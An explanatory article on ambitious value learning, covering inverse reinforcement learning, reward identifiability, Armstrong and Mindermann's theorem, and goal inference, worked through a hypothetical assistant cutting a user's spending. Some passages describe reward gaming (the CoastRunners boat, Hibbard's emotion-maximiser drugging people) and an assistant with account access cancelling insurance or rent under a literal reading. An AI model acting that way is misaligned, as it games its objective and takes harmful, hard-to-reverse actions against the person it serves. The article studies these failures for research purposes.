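# Ambitious value learning: inferring what a person wants, and why many readings survive the inference

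## Learning what a person wants, and why a request does not settle it

Ambitious value learning is a proposal in AI alignment, the field that tries to make artificial intelligence act as people want it to. The machine learns what a person cares about by studying that person, rather than from a goal someone writes down, and then pursues it more capably than the person could. The usual definition comes from AI safety researcher Rohin Shah's *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018), the first post in a sequence that examines whether the idea can work.

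Shah presents ambitious value learning as an answer to what he calls the specification problem, the problem of defining the behaviour we would want from an AI system. He stresses the word "defining" because computing that behaviour is a separate job, so a solution can be hopelessly impractical to run. It may assume unlimited computing power and unlimited data, including data from experiments that no one could carry out, such as putting a person in any simulated environment, giving them false memories of the life that led there, and recording what they do. These assumptions remove several practical worries, such as a machine acting before it has finished learning, but they don't settle whether any amount of data about a person can identify the right goal for a machine. In the comments under his post, Shah wrote that ambitious value learning is difficult and probably the wrong thing to aim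 for.

The *principal* is the person on whose behalf a machine acts and whose wishes it tries to serve. A *policy* is a rule that says what an agent, human or machine, does in every situation. A *reward function* scores situations and actions by how much the agent wants them. A *utility function* does the same for whole histories, so it can give credit for a promise made in March and kept in June. In Shah's model, the machine learns an explicit utility function from human behaviour and then chooses the actions with the highest expected utility. Shah assumes this model without arguing for it.

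The term is still in use. In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the character it wants its Claude models to have. The document generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Claude's new constitution* (2026) called the plan "wildly optimistic about ambitious value learning". The commenter worried that if a system has complicated goals of its own, its refusal to cooperate no longer works as a clear warning sign.

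### Why not copy people, or write the goal down?

A machine that copies a person can at best match that person, though imitation looks safer. Much of the hope for advanced AI rests on its doing things that people cannot, and Shah's "ambitious" refers to this gap. The machine should make the world better for people than they could have made it themselves, so it needs to know what they were trying to achieve, even where they failed.

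Writing the goal by hand has often gone wrong. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) describes how an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners circled endlessly, collecting points without ever finishing the race. Nate Soares (2015) argues in *The Value Learning Problem* that such results are to be expected, because a hand-written goal usually mentions only some of the things people care about, and a strong optimiser will often push the others to extreme values if that raises the score even slightly.

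His example is a 2001 suggestion by the researcher Bill Hibbard. Train a simple system to recognise positive emotion in faces, voices and body language, then build a powerful system that brings about as much recognised emotion as possible. The goal contains nothing about the size or moral worth of the things that display the emotion, so the top score goes to enormous numbers of cheap animatronic figures. Suppose the designers then require real humans. The system can drug them. If the designers forbid drugs, it can stimulate the pleasure centres of the brain directly. Each patch closes one route and leaves the system maximising the same quantity. (Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw.)

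Soares compares the problem to vision. Writing a formal test for whether a video contains a cat is close to impossible, yet engineers can train systems that recognise cats. Perhaps a machine could learn what is valuable in a similarly indirect way. The nearest existing technique is *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent receives a reward signal and learns a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), infers the reward function from observed behaviour. They also described the whole set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and this set generally has many members.

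### The burning building

An older, less technical version of this difficulty appears in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), which describes the Outcome Pump, an imaginary device that resets time until a specified outcome occurs. In his example, your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building and you cannot reach her. The device does not accept instructions in English, so you show it her photograph and give outcomes a higher score the farther she is from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body far from the centre. If you add a condition against explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

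In Yudkowsky's example, you wish for your mother to be saved from a burning building. You want her alive, but also unburned, not traumatised, and still in touch with the people she knows. You would accept the death of the family dog to save her, though you would rather avoid it. You would also have to decide whether to accept the death of a convicted murderer. Every attempt to complete the wish requires another judgement, and Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". A genie that shared all your standards of judgement would be safe, but you would hardly need to tell it your wish.

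Yudkowsky added a note to the essay in May 2024 to clarify that his point concerns how much information has to go into what a machine *wants*, whatever it can predict. He was rejecting a common reading of the essay as a prediction that machines would fail to understand human values. Soares also separates understanding from wanting, using the example that people understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction but use contraception anyway.

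The Outcome Pump is also easy to criticize because it does not understand language. An assistant that understands English would not need to be told that an explosion does not count as a rescue. So we should consider a request where the listener understands every word.

### Maya's request

Maya, a hypothetical person, spends $3,300 a month: $1,500 goes to rent, $450 to health insurance, $400 to groceries, $350 to restaurants and delivered meals, $300 to her brother, $200 to transport, $60 to a gym, and $40 to three streaming services. She has given a software assistant access to her bank account and email, with authority to cancel contracts and sign new ones. One evening she types, "Cut my monthly spending," and goes to bed.

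A *reading* is an interpretation of what she wants that is consistent with the evidence so far. Four readings come to mind quickly, and they match the first four items on Gabriel's list of six possible targets for alignment.

**The literal words** of her request include no amount, no deadline and no list of things to leave alone. Cancelling the streaming services would satisfy them, and so would moving the gym membership to annual billing, even if she then paid more over the year. Cancelling the health insurance would also satisfy them, and would save more than any other single step short of giving up her home. An assistant that only drove the total down would stop paying the rent as well. Gabriel calls this target *instructions* and gives the example of King Midas, who got exactly the golden touch he asked for. He finds fairly clear agreement among technical researchers that extreme literalism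 is a mistake.

Almost anyone who heard Maya would take her to mean that she wants roughly the same life for less money. Gabriel calls this her *expressed intentions*. Askell and colleagues at Anthropic ask Claude for something close to it, telling it to look for the most plausible interpretation of what its principals want and to attend to standards that a user would never think to mention. An assistant that did this would keep Maya housed, but her expressed intentions don't settle whether to cut the restaurants or the money for her brother. They also leave open a cheaper insurance policy, which looks like exactly the kind of saving she had in mind but would make her pay the first $9,000 of any treatment herself, such as for a broken leg.

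Maya may have had no view about any of this when she typed her request. Gabriel cites the philosopher Michael Bratman, who holds that intentions belong to partial plans that people fill in as they go. An assistant that works through the night will reach the gaps in Maya's plan before she does. Her intention may also be a bad one. If she believes that insurance is a waste of money for healthy people her age, then she meant to cancel it, and an assistant that understands her perfectly will harm her by doing so.

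Two years of bank statements and emails show that Maya orders food on most weeknights, seldom goes to the gym, skipped two medical check-ups and never made an insurance claim. This record fits several accounts of what she wants. She may value delivered meals and care little about health insurance. She may also dislike the food and order it because she gets home too late to cook. She may have made no claims because she has been lucky with her health, or she may dread doctors but be frantic without insurance.

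Insurance is especially awkward for this reading because its value depends on an event that is not in the record. Gabriel makes the general point that *revealed preferences* are informative about choices people actually face, but much less so about rare situations such as emergencies, which can matter most. He adds that people sometimes prefer what harms them, and that people with few opportunities may learn to want less. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not a sufficient basis for alignment.

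**What she would have wanted on reflection.** Gabriel uses *ideal preferences* in his abstract and *informed preferences* in his list to mean what a person would want if they were rational and informed. A stronger version, extrapolated volition, is what they would want after further reflection too. Maya would probably keep her insurance if she saw a few hospital bills. It is harder to predict whether she would keep supporting her brother, because one train of thought leads her to conclude that he should support himself, and another that the $300 is the best money she spends. She might also decide that her spending was never the problem and that she needs a different job.

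Reflection does not guarantee a harmless answer either. Gabriel, following David Hume, argues that full information and sound reasoning about means are compatible with any end, including self-harm. A fully informed Maya could accept the odds and drop the cover. Nobody can observe this better-informed Maya, so the assistant has to infer what she would want from the same emails and bank statements as before.

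The two remaining targets on Gabriel's list depend less on what Maya wants. Under *interests*, the assistant does what is objectively best for her, so it keeps the insurance even if she objects. This prevents the worst outcome but gives her less say in her own life. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Positive Alignment* for building AI that supports human flourishing, but warn that this could become paternalistic without respect for different conceptions of a good life. Under *values*, the assistant does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it. Her brother then counts for his own sake, even though he is not the principal.

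Gabriel prefers this last target because a moral principle can combine the others by letting Maya give the directions within limits that protect her and other people. He grants that somebody must then choose the principles, and that it is unclear who has the right to. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) criticizes his definition of values as too vague to put into practice.

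### What the assistant is missing

Maya's case shows *underdetermination*, meaning that the evidence fits several incompatible readings. Vague wording is only part of the problem. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls a request "underspecified" when it and its context together fail to fix one course of action, so the same sentence can be clear in one setting and open in another. If Maya had spent the afternoon complaining about her streaming bills, her message would have been much easier to act on. Underspecified requests can be dangerous even without ill will. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tests software agents on harmless-looking instructions where the hazard comes entirely from what the user left unstated, and *AM-Bench* (2026) advises users to state their limits before they delegate rather than rely on an agent to infer them from the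 goal.

A *prior* is the weight a learner gives each hypothesis before seeing the evidence. *Regret* is the value lost by not following the best possible policy, as measured by the true reward function. Suppose the assistant considers two hypotheses about the insurance. Under the first, Maya does not care about cover, and keeping it wastes $5,400 a year. Under the second, she cares a great deal, and cancelling would leave her worse off by the equivalent of $20,000 a year, after counting the saving.

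Suppose the prior for the indifferent Maya is 75% and the evidence favours neither hypothesis. Keeping the insurance then has an expected regret of 0.75 × $5,400, or $4,050, while cancelling has an expected regret of 0.25 × $20,000, or $5,000. The assistant should keep the policy even though it thinks she probably doesn't want it. If the prior is 80%, the figures become $4,320 and $4,000, and the assistant should cancel. A five-point change in the prior reverses the decision, and the assistant can't tell from Maya's bank statements which prior is correct.

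Uncertainty about what a person wants causes trouble only when the possible readings call for different actions. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a learner that does not ask about a situation where it already knows the best action, even if it does not know the exact reward. Similarly, the assistant does not need to find out how fond Maya is of her flat if it knows not to stop her rent payments.

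Researchers disagree about what a machine should do in that position. Their answers fall into five broad views:

1. Simplicity and background knowledge can single out a person's values, because a machine that favours simple explanations and already knows a great deal about people will find most readings of Maya far-fetched.
2. People must supply assumptions about human error, since behaviour alone cannot show whether Maya's skipped check-ups were a lapse or a preference.
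3. Maya's values are what she would want if she knew more and had thought for longer, and the machine should try to work out that verdict and act on it.
4. The machine should stay uncertain about what Maya wants, ask her when the answer matters, and hold back from steps that she could not reverse.
5. The machine should aim at less than Maya's values, for instance through narrow value learning, in which it learns only the preferences and subgoals that a limited task requires, such as, in an example from Paul Christiano's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, that she wants an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone.

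## How the same behaviour fits many different values

Supporters of all five views can accept the same mathematics. It assumes that the learner knows the person's policy completely, which no real assistant does. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that if every situation keeps recurring, an observer can record how often the person takes each action in it, and these frequencies converge on the true probabilities. Any ambiguity that remains once the policy is known cannot come from a shortage of data.

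The usual model is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, and the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 one step from now counts as 9 now. The agent tries to maximize the expected sum of its discounted rewards.

Some ambiguities are harmless, like the doubt about how fond Maya is of her flat. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) give a general test in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. An ambiguity is harmless if all the reward functions that would have produced the same data lead to the same result in the intended use, such as the same best policy. If they do not, more data from the same source will not help.

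### Units and indifference

Suppose four places give Maya rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4. If we subtract 1 from each and divide by 3, the rewards become 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, but her best choices stay the same. Amin and Singh (2016) use these numbers in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and compare the change to counting in cents instead of dollars. They prove that multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, leaves optimal behaviour unchanged in every environment. (Their environments never end. If Maya could end the process early, an extra constant reward per step would give her a reason to continue.) The scale matters when a machine has to weigh Maya's loss against her brother's, because their behaviour doesn't show how to put their rewards on a common scale.

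A reward function that is zero everywhere also fits everything Maya does. If she wants nothing, every policy is optimal for her, including paying the rent and ordering noodles on Tuesdays. According to Cao and colleagues, Ng and Russell responded by picking the reward function that most clearly separates the observed policy from its alternatives. This criterion for choosing among explanations excludes the zero function, even though no observation contradicts it.

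Amin and Singh show that no number of experiments would contradict the reading that Maya is indifferent, either. An indifferent person may happen to behave exactly as Maya does, so an algorithm guaranteed to identify indifferent people would misjudge some people who do have preferences. Amin and Singh therefore require a learner to succeed only with people who are not indifferent. This exception matters little in practice, since an assistant that took Maya to want nothing would have no reason to act on her request.

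### Potential shaping

A less obvious change gives each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for every move from s to s′. Take γ = 0.9, Φ(home) = 0 and Φ(office) = 10. Maya's trip to the office now earns an extra 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, and her trip home earns an extra 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10. The trip home comes one step later, so it counts for 0.9 × −10 = −9. The round trip therefore adds exactly 0.

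Maya gains nothing by staying at the office either. Each step there adds 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, and an endless run of these, discounted from the second step onwards, adds up to −9, which cancels the 9 she gained by arriving. In general, each later state's potential is added when she arrives and subtracted when she leaves, and the two cancel, leaving only −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Maya can't affect where she started, so the change gives her no reason to act differently.

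Ng, Harada and Russell proved this result and a converse in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). Without further knowledge of the environment, the only other transformation guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged is multiplying the reward by a positive constant, which changes only its units.

An observer who sees Maya commute therefore cannot tell apart a woman who is neutral about commuting and one who gains 9 from each trip in and loses 10 on each trip home. This ambiguity passes Skalse and colleagues' test if the machine only has to find the best policy for the same world and discount factor. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) make practical use of this in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. The leftover term is the same for every policy, so it cancels when we subtract one policy's value from another's.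 Under their assumptions about how people choose, an analyst can estimate how much better one policy is than another without knowing the reward function.

Different values that explain the same behaviour can predict different choices when circumstances change. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey this problem alongside its older counterpart in economics, where researchers have long inferred preferences from choices over time. One of their examples is Denmark's tax on new cars, which has been high for so long that past data show little about what drivers would do under a lower one. To predict the effect of a cut, economists had to estimate what drivers cared about and then simulate their choices. An explanation that merely reproduces behaviour under the existing tax could give the wrong forecast.

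Data from one environment can also fit rewards that differ by more than shaping. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, give the simple example of an agent that moves from A to B, where the agent may like B or dislike A. If the agent always takes its best action, an observer learns which action is best in each state but little about how much better it is than the others. A somewhat random agent is more informative, because how often it chooses a worse action shows how much worse that action is.

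Cao and colleagues calculate how much the behaviour of one standard kind of random agent leaves undetermined about its rewards. With 100 states and 5 actions, there are 500 rewards to find, one for each action in each state. The action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only 4 independent numbers per state, or 400 in total. The remaining 100 unknowns correspond to the value of being in each state. For any choice of these values, exactly one reward function produces the observed policy.

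### What more environments reveal

Suppose we can also watch Maya when she cares less about the future, with γ = 0.5. The extra rewards of 9 for going in and −10 for coming home cancel at γ = 0.9, but at γ = 0.5 a round trip adds 9 + 0.5 × (−10) = 4. The two hypotheses now predict different behaviour, because a Maya with these rewards would commute more than a Maya who is neutral about it.

A change in how the world works can have the same effect. Suppose the reward of 9 is for setting off, and a rail strike leaves Maya stuck at home half the time. She gets the 9 on every attempt but loses 10 on a return trip only when she has arrived, so an attempt adds 9 + 0.9 × 0.5 × (−10) = 4.5. If the 9 is for *arriving*, the strike has no such effect, because failed attempts add nothing and successful ones still add up to zero. The value of a new environment therefore depends on whether we let rewards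 depend on where an action leads, or only on the state and the action.

Cao and colleagues prove that, for rewards that depend only on the state and the action, policies from two environments can be enough to determine the rewards up to an added constant. A single reward function must explain the policies in both environments. The environments must also differ enough in their discount factors or dynamics that any change to the rewards beyond adding a constant would alter the policy in at least one of them. If they barely differ, small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the rewards. The observer also needs to know the discount factors. Van der Laan and colleagues treat theirs as known, because recovering it from choices takes further assumptions or other information.

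Amin and Singh let the learner design the environments in which it observes the agent. In their model, rewards depend only on the state, and the agent always behaves optimally. A learner that can try any dynamics needs only a small, logarithmic number of experiments to recover everything about the reward function except its units. If it has to choose from a fixed list of environments, picking the most informative one each time is close to the best possible strategy. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) applies the same remedy to new tasks. A related proposal has a person and a machine act together so that the person can clear up the machine's uncertainty, but the paper points out that the ambiguity remains as long as they share only one environment.

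*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the identifiability results from finite lists of states and actions to much more general spaces, including continuous ones. It also proves that, when rewards are a weighted sum of given features, certain estimation errors shrink in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. A hundred times as much data cuts the paper's error bound by a factor of about a hundred, compared with about ten in earlier results. This faster learning reduces the error that comes from a finite sample, but it does not separate reward functions that would produce identical samples.

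Shehab and colleagues let the rewards change over time, which adds a new ambiguity at every step. To choose among the possible explanations, they look for the one with the fewest changes or the fewest underlying features. Economists often fix the reward of one reference action instead, for instance by setting the value of walking away to zero. Both methods get a definite answer by adding an assumption, and if that assumption is wrong, the answer may be wrong too.

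Reasonable assumptions can be enough for a limited task. Rawat and Rust describe a route-preference model for Google Maps with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips. They believe it is the largest published real-world use of inverse reinforcement learning. The model improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. Its designers could safely assume that most drivers were trying to reach their destinations without too much time or trouble.

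### When the person's rationality is unknown

All the identifiability results above assume a known connection between what people want and what they do. The simplest connection is perfect optimisation. The *Boltzmann-rational* rule allows for mistakes. Under it, a person usually takes the better option but sometimes takes a worse one, and the worse an option is, the less often they take it.

Suppose Maya buys lunch on 8 working days in 10 and brings it from home on the other two. Write r(buy) and r(bring) for the two rewards. Under the Boltzmann rule, the probability that she buys lunch is

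e^(β r(buy)) / (e^(β r(buy)) + e^(β r(bring))).

The parameter β measures how reliably she follows her preferences. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she takes the better option almost every time. (When choices have later consequences, the rule compares long-run values instead of immediate rewards.) Her odds of buying are 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1, so

β × (r(buy) − r(bring)) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

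The record determines the product of β and the difference in value, but not either factor alone. If β = 1, buying lunch is better for Maya by 1.39. If β = 0.1, she is much less reliable and the difference must be 13.9. If β = −1, the difference is −1.39, so she prefers to bring lunch from home but tends to do the opposite of what she wants.

Researchers usually fix β in advance. Skalse and colleagues define the Boltzmann rule only for β above zero, which excludes the reversed preference. Cao and colleagues assume they know the corresponding noise parameter. Van der Laan and colleagues note that behaviour does not identify the noise and the scale of the rewards separately, so they set the noise to 1 and measure rewards in the resulting units.

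That is harmless if Maya is equally reliable in everything she does. Suppose she also agrees to her brother's requests for an extra $20 nine times in ten, so that β times the difference in value is ln 9 ≈ 2.20. With the same β for both decisions, saying yes to her brother matters to her about 1.6 times as much as buying lunch. But if she thinks carefully about her brother and hardly thinks about lunch, β might be 4 for him and 1 for lunch. The differences in value are then 0.55 for her brother and 1.39 for lunch, so lunch matters about 2.5 times as much. An assistant looking for something to cut would choose lunch in the first case and the money for her brother in the second.

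Even if we knew β, we still couldn't explain the two packed lunches. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that two models from different fields predict exactly the same choices. In the economists' model, Maya always does what is best for her, but we can't see some of her reasons, such as leftovers in the fridge. In the machine-learning model, she gets a bonus for keeping her choices varied. Other researchers use the same formula to describe mistakes. An assistant designed to do better than Maya should order her lunch every day if the packed lunches were mistakes, but should skip those days if she had leftovers.

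### Any behaviour, any values

Real people don't follow the Boltzmann rule exactly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that human errors are often systematic, as when people put off the same unpleasant task every week. A learner that treats repeated errors as random noise will eventually conclude that the person wanted the result, for example that Maya likes missing her check-ups.

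Armstrong and Mindermann therefore start without any rule for how people err. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p. The planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all of the person's skill, bias and carelessness. If π is Maya's policy, a pair (p, R) is compatible with her behaviour when p(R) = π. The learner already knows π and the environment perfectly, so it can predict everything she will do. It still has to split her behaviour into what she wants and how she goes about getting it.

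Their Theorem 1 has two parts:

1. For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.
2. For every planner p and every policy π that p can produce, there is a reward function R such that p(R) = π.

To prove the first part, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function R, so that p(R) = π. The second part follows from what it means for a planner to be able to produce a policy. So Maya's behaviour rules out no reward functions, and it rules out only those planners that could never have produced it.

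The proof is short, and Armstrong and Mindermann themselves call it trivial. They compare it to Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. A probabilistic treatment has the same gap. To calculate how likely Maya's behaviour is if she has a certain reward function, we have to average over the planners she might have, which requires knowing how probable each planner is before we observe her behaviour.

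Their Lemma 6 gives three extreme pairs that fit any policy. In the first, Maya has the zero reward function and an *indifferent planner*, which would return her actual policy whatever she wanted. On this reading, she has habits but no preferences, so an assistant has nothing to serve.

In the second, the planner is *greedy*, meaning it always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The reward function gives 1 to whatever Maya does in each situation and 0 to everything else. On this account, she is perfectly rational, and she wanted to skip both medical check-ups and to pay for a gym she rarely visits. An assistant with this reward function could do no better than copy her, which defeats the purpose of ambitious value learning.

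The third pair reverses both parts. The planner is *anti-greedy*, so it always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward function gives −1 to whatever Maya does and 0 to everything else. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour is the same. But under this interpretation Maya dislikes everything she does, and an assistant that acted on it would stop paying her rent because she has always paid it.

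The same reversal works for any pair. Suppose (p, R) is a sensible description of Maya, with a realistic mix of skill and weakness. We can define a planner −p that flips the sign of any reward function before applying p. The pair (−p, −R) then predicts her behaviour equally well, but a machine that used it to help her would choose the worst possible actions by the standard of R. Few people would believe that (−p, −R) describes her. Anyone who thinks simplicity and background knowledge can single out a person's values has to explain why a machine would be justified in rejecting it too.

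Armstrong and Mindermann take a bound on regret from Everitt and colleagues (2017), who studied agents that receive a corrupted version of their true reward. If the true reward function could be anything, every policy has some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy and any reward function.

A single choice shows where the half comes from. Suppose the assistant must either keep or cancel Maya's insurance, and each option has a reward between −1 and 1. Its regret is largest, at 2, when it picks an option worth −1 and the other is worth 1. If it always keeps the insurance, Maya's values could be the ones that make its regret 2, and the same is true if it always cancels. Tossing a fair coin gives the lowest worst-case expected regret, which is 1, half the maximum.

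This bound is a worst case over every conceivable reward function, including absurd ones, and it doesn't indicate how likely a large loss is. The assistant that thought Maya was probably indifferent to insurance could make a reasonable decision because it had a prior of 75% or 80%; without a prior, it would be in the situation the bound describes.

### Why more environments need not help

Watching Maya in more situations helped with potential shaping because both hypotheses assumed that she would pursue her rewards in the same way in every environment, so a change in the environment could make them predict different behaviour. When the planner is unknown, we can't make that assumption, so watching her in more situations may not help.

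We can treat any collection of environments as one large environment, in which each state also records which of the original environments Maya is in. Her behaviour across all of them is then a single policy, so Theorem 1 still applies. A new observation may rule out a particular pairing of planner and reward function, but the same reward function will fit her behaviour when paired with another planner, so it remains a candidate.

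Observing more environments does help if we assume that some things stay fixed. Suppose the price of lunch rises by $2 and Maya now buys it on 6 days in 10. Her odds of buying it have fallen from 4 to 1.5, and the logarithm of the odds from 1.39 to 0.41. If she follows the Boltzmann rule with the same β as before, and money is worth the same to her throughout, then each extra dollar lowers the logarithm by 0.49. Buying lunch at the old price was therefore worth about $2.80 more to her than bringing it. We still do not know β, but if it is positive, we do not need it to measure this choice in dollars.

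Our observations still leave the sign of β open. If β = −1, Maya would rather bring her lunch and have less money, but she tends to act against both preferences. She would buy lunch on 8 days in 10 at the old price and on 6 at the new one, as we observed. To exclude this possibility, we have to assume that she prefers more money to less. Armstrong and Mindermann call such an assumption *normative*, meaning that it concerns a person's values or rationality and that observation alone cannot establish it. Few people would dispute this assumption, but it is much harder to agree on what to assume about the skipped check-ups.

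## The view that simplicity and background knowledge can single out the values

Almost nobody who read Maya's bank statements would conclude that she hates everything she does. People constantly guess each other's aims from very little evidence, and they are right often enough to rely on those guesses at work and at home. Supporters of this view take that as a sign that a machine could do the same.

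Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, open with a woman who is walking down the street, stops, turns and runs back the way she came. Explanations come to mind at once. Perhaps she changed her mind about where she was going, or had just finished an errand, such as posting a letter. Baker and colleagues propose that observers have a rough model of how people plan and run it backwards, using Bayes' rule:

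P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The first factor on the right is how likely the actions would be if the person had that goal and planned sensibly, with some noise. The second is the prior.

To test this, they showed 16 people a dot moving through simple mazes towards one of three marked goals, A, B or C, and asked which one it was after. In some mazes a solid wall blocked the way, and in others the wall had a gap that offered a short cut to B. When the dot went round a wall with a gap, people thought B less likely than when it took the same path round a solid wall, because they were comparing what it did with what it would have done if it had wanted B. When it turned towards B after all, they quickly changed their minds. In the model that best matched these judgments, the dot usually kept its goal but occasionally switched.

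Baker and colleagues call the inference an ill-posed problem that people can solve only with strong prior knowledge of what others are likely to think and want. The experiment provided much of that knowledge by limiting the dot's possible destinations to A, B or C, for both the participants and the models.

### Goals recovered from failed plans

The Boltzmann rule puts the noise in each separate action, but people also often fail because they do not think far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presents an algorithm built around this kind of failure. In its model, a person searches for a plan until a randomly drawn budget of effort runs out, carries out whatever partial plan they have found, and then plans again.

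The algorithm, *sequential inverse plan search*, works roughly as follows:

1. It draws a set of hypotheses from the prior, each with a possible goal.
2. For each hypothesis, it simulates a partial plan that a limited planner might make.
3. As it observes each new step, it gives more weight to the hypotheses whose plans fit and less to the others.
4. It extends a simulated plan only when the person has gone past its end or the situation has departed from it.
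5. When a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, it can drop the weak ones and try out new goals or plans, so that a goal it had discarded can return.

This saves a lot of computing, because the algorithm never has to work out the best policy for every goal in advance. It can also infer the agent's goal when its plan fails. In one maze, the agent wants a blue gem behind two locked doors, and each key works only once. The agent uses its first key to open a door and get closer to the gem, without first collecting the other keys it needs, and gets stuck. The algorithm still infers that the agent wants the blue gem, because opening that door makes sense as a short-sighted attempt to reach it.

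With three gems as possible goals, the algorithm ranked the true goal first in 74% of cases after a quarter of the agent's path. When the agent was stacking lettered blocks to spell one of five words, the figure rose from 78% after a quarter of the path to 91% after three quarters. With twenty possible attacks on a computer network, it rose from 65% to 87%. A standard Bayesian form of inverse reinforcement learning did no better than chance on the gems and the network attacks, because its calculations had not converged. A version that was given the complete paths in advance, which would be impossible in live use, did better than the new algorithm on the network attacks.

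The flawed paths in these tests came from the same model of planning that the algorithm assumed, which made the goals easier to infer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore tried it on paths from five volunteers. After three quarters of a path, it ranked the true goal first in 79% of cases with the gems and 73% with the blocks. In another small test, eight people guessed the agent's goal as they watched it. The algorithm's guesses correlated with theirs at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for the older method.

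The same reasoning applies to Maya's dinners. Suppose her receipts show that she buys fresh vegetables on Sunday and orders in on Monday. The assistant considers two goals, cooking at home and eating delivered food, and starts at 50% for each. If she wants to cook, say she has a 60% chance of buying vegetables and a 70% chance of ordering in anyway, because she underestimates how late she will get home. If she prefers delivered food, the chances are 10% and 90%. Multiplying each pair gives 0.42 and 0.09, so her failed plan to cook raises the probability that she wants to cook to 0.42/0.51, or about 82%.

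The result depends on the list of goals as well as the figures for how badly Maya plans. A desire to watch vegetables rot would explain her receipts even better, but it wasn't on the list. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their work. Their algorithm chose among 3 to 20 goals that they had specified, but there is no obvious limit to the goals people pursue.

### Values inferred from other values

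Even someone who read Maya's actions perfectly would learn little about her preferences on hospital bills, because she has never had a large one. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) calls this the value generalization problem. He gives the example that he has never met a certain cousin of Emmanuel Macron, but is confident that this person does not want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. He can infer this without having seen the cousin run away from scorpions, because it follows from a wish to stay healthy and unhurt.

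People want many things as a means to other things, so de Font-Reaulx proposes that machines infer values from other values as well as from behaviour. If Miriam gets a flu vaccination, we can infer that she values being vaccinated, and from this that she values not having the flu. Conversely, we can predict that someone who fears the flu will want the vaccine. An ordinary utility function can record how much Miriam values each outcome, but not that she wants one for the sake of the other.

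He writes the value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + … + Impact(o, xₙ),

where r(o) is what o is worth to the person in itself, and x₁ to xₙ are the other outcomes it affects. In its simple form, the impact of o on x is how much better the person finds x than its absence, multiplied by how much they believe o raises the chance of x.

Suppose avoiding serious medical debt is worth the equivalent of $300,000 to Maya, and she believes insurance raises her chance of avoiding it this year from 96% to 99%. If she gets nothing else from the insurance, it is worth 0.03 × $300,000, or $9,000, to her, which is more than the $5,400 she pays. The assistant has worked out a preference she never showed. But if she believes insurance raises the chance by only one percentage point, it is worth $3,000 to her, and she should want to cancel.

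If that belief is false, the assistant has to decide whether to use her estimate or a better one. De Font-Reaulx leaves this question open, giving the example of someone who smokes only because they think it is nearly harmless. His method also assumes that people want the means to their ends. But Maya may dread debt and still resent every insurance payment, and the assistant would then need to know which feeling is mistaken.

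### Does the simplest explanation contain the true values?

These methods all start with a lot of human knowledge. A stronger claim is that the learner needs almost none, because the simplest explanation of everything Maya does will contain her true values. Armstrong and Mindermann argue against this claim, which would otherwise be an attractive way around their first theorem.

They measure the simplicity of each pair of planner and reward function by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the pair. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves the weight of a hypothesis.

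Their Proposition 7 concerns the three degenerate pairs, in which Maya wants nothing, wants exactly what she does, or hates everything she does. Applying the planner to the reward function in the shortest pair that fits her behaviour produces her policy, and a few more lines of code turn that policy into a degenerate pair. For instance, the extra code can wrap the policy in a planner that ignores what Maya wants, and attach a reward of zero. If the shortest pair takes a million bits and the extra code takes 200, the degenerate pair needs at most 1,000,200 bits.

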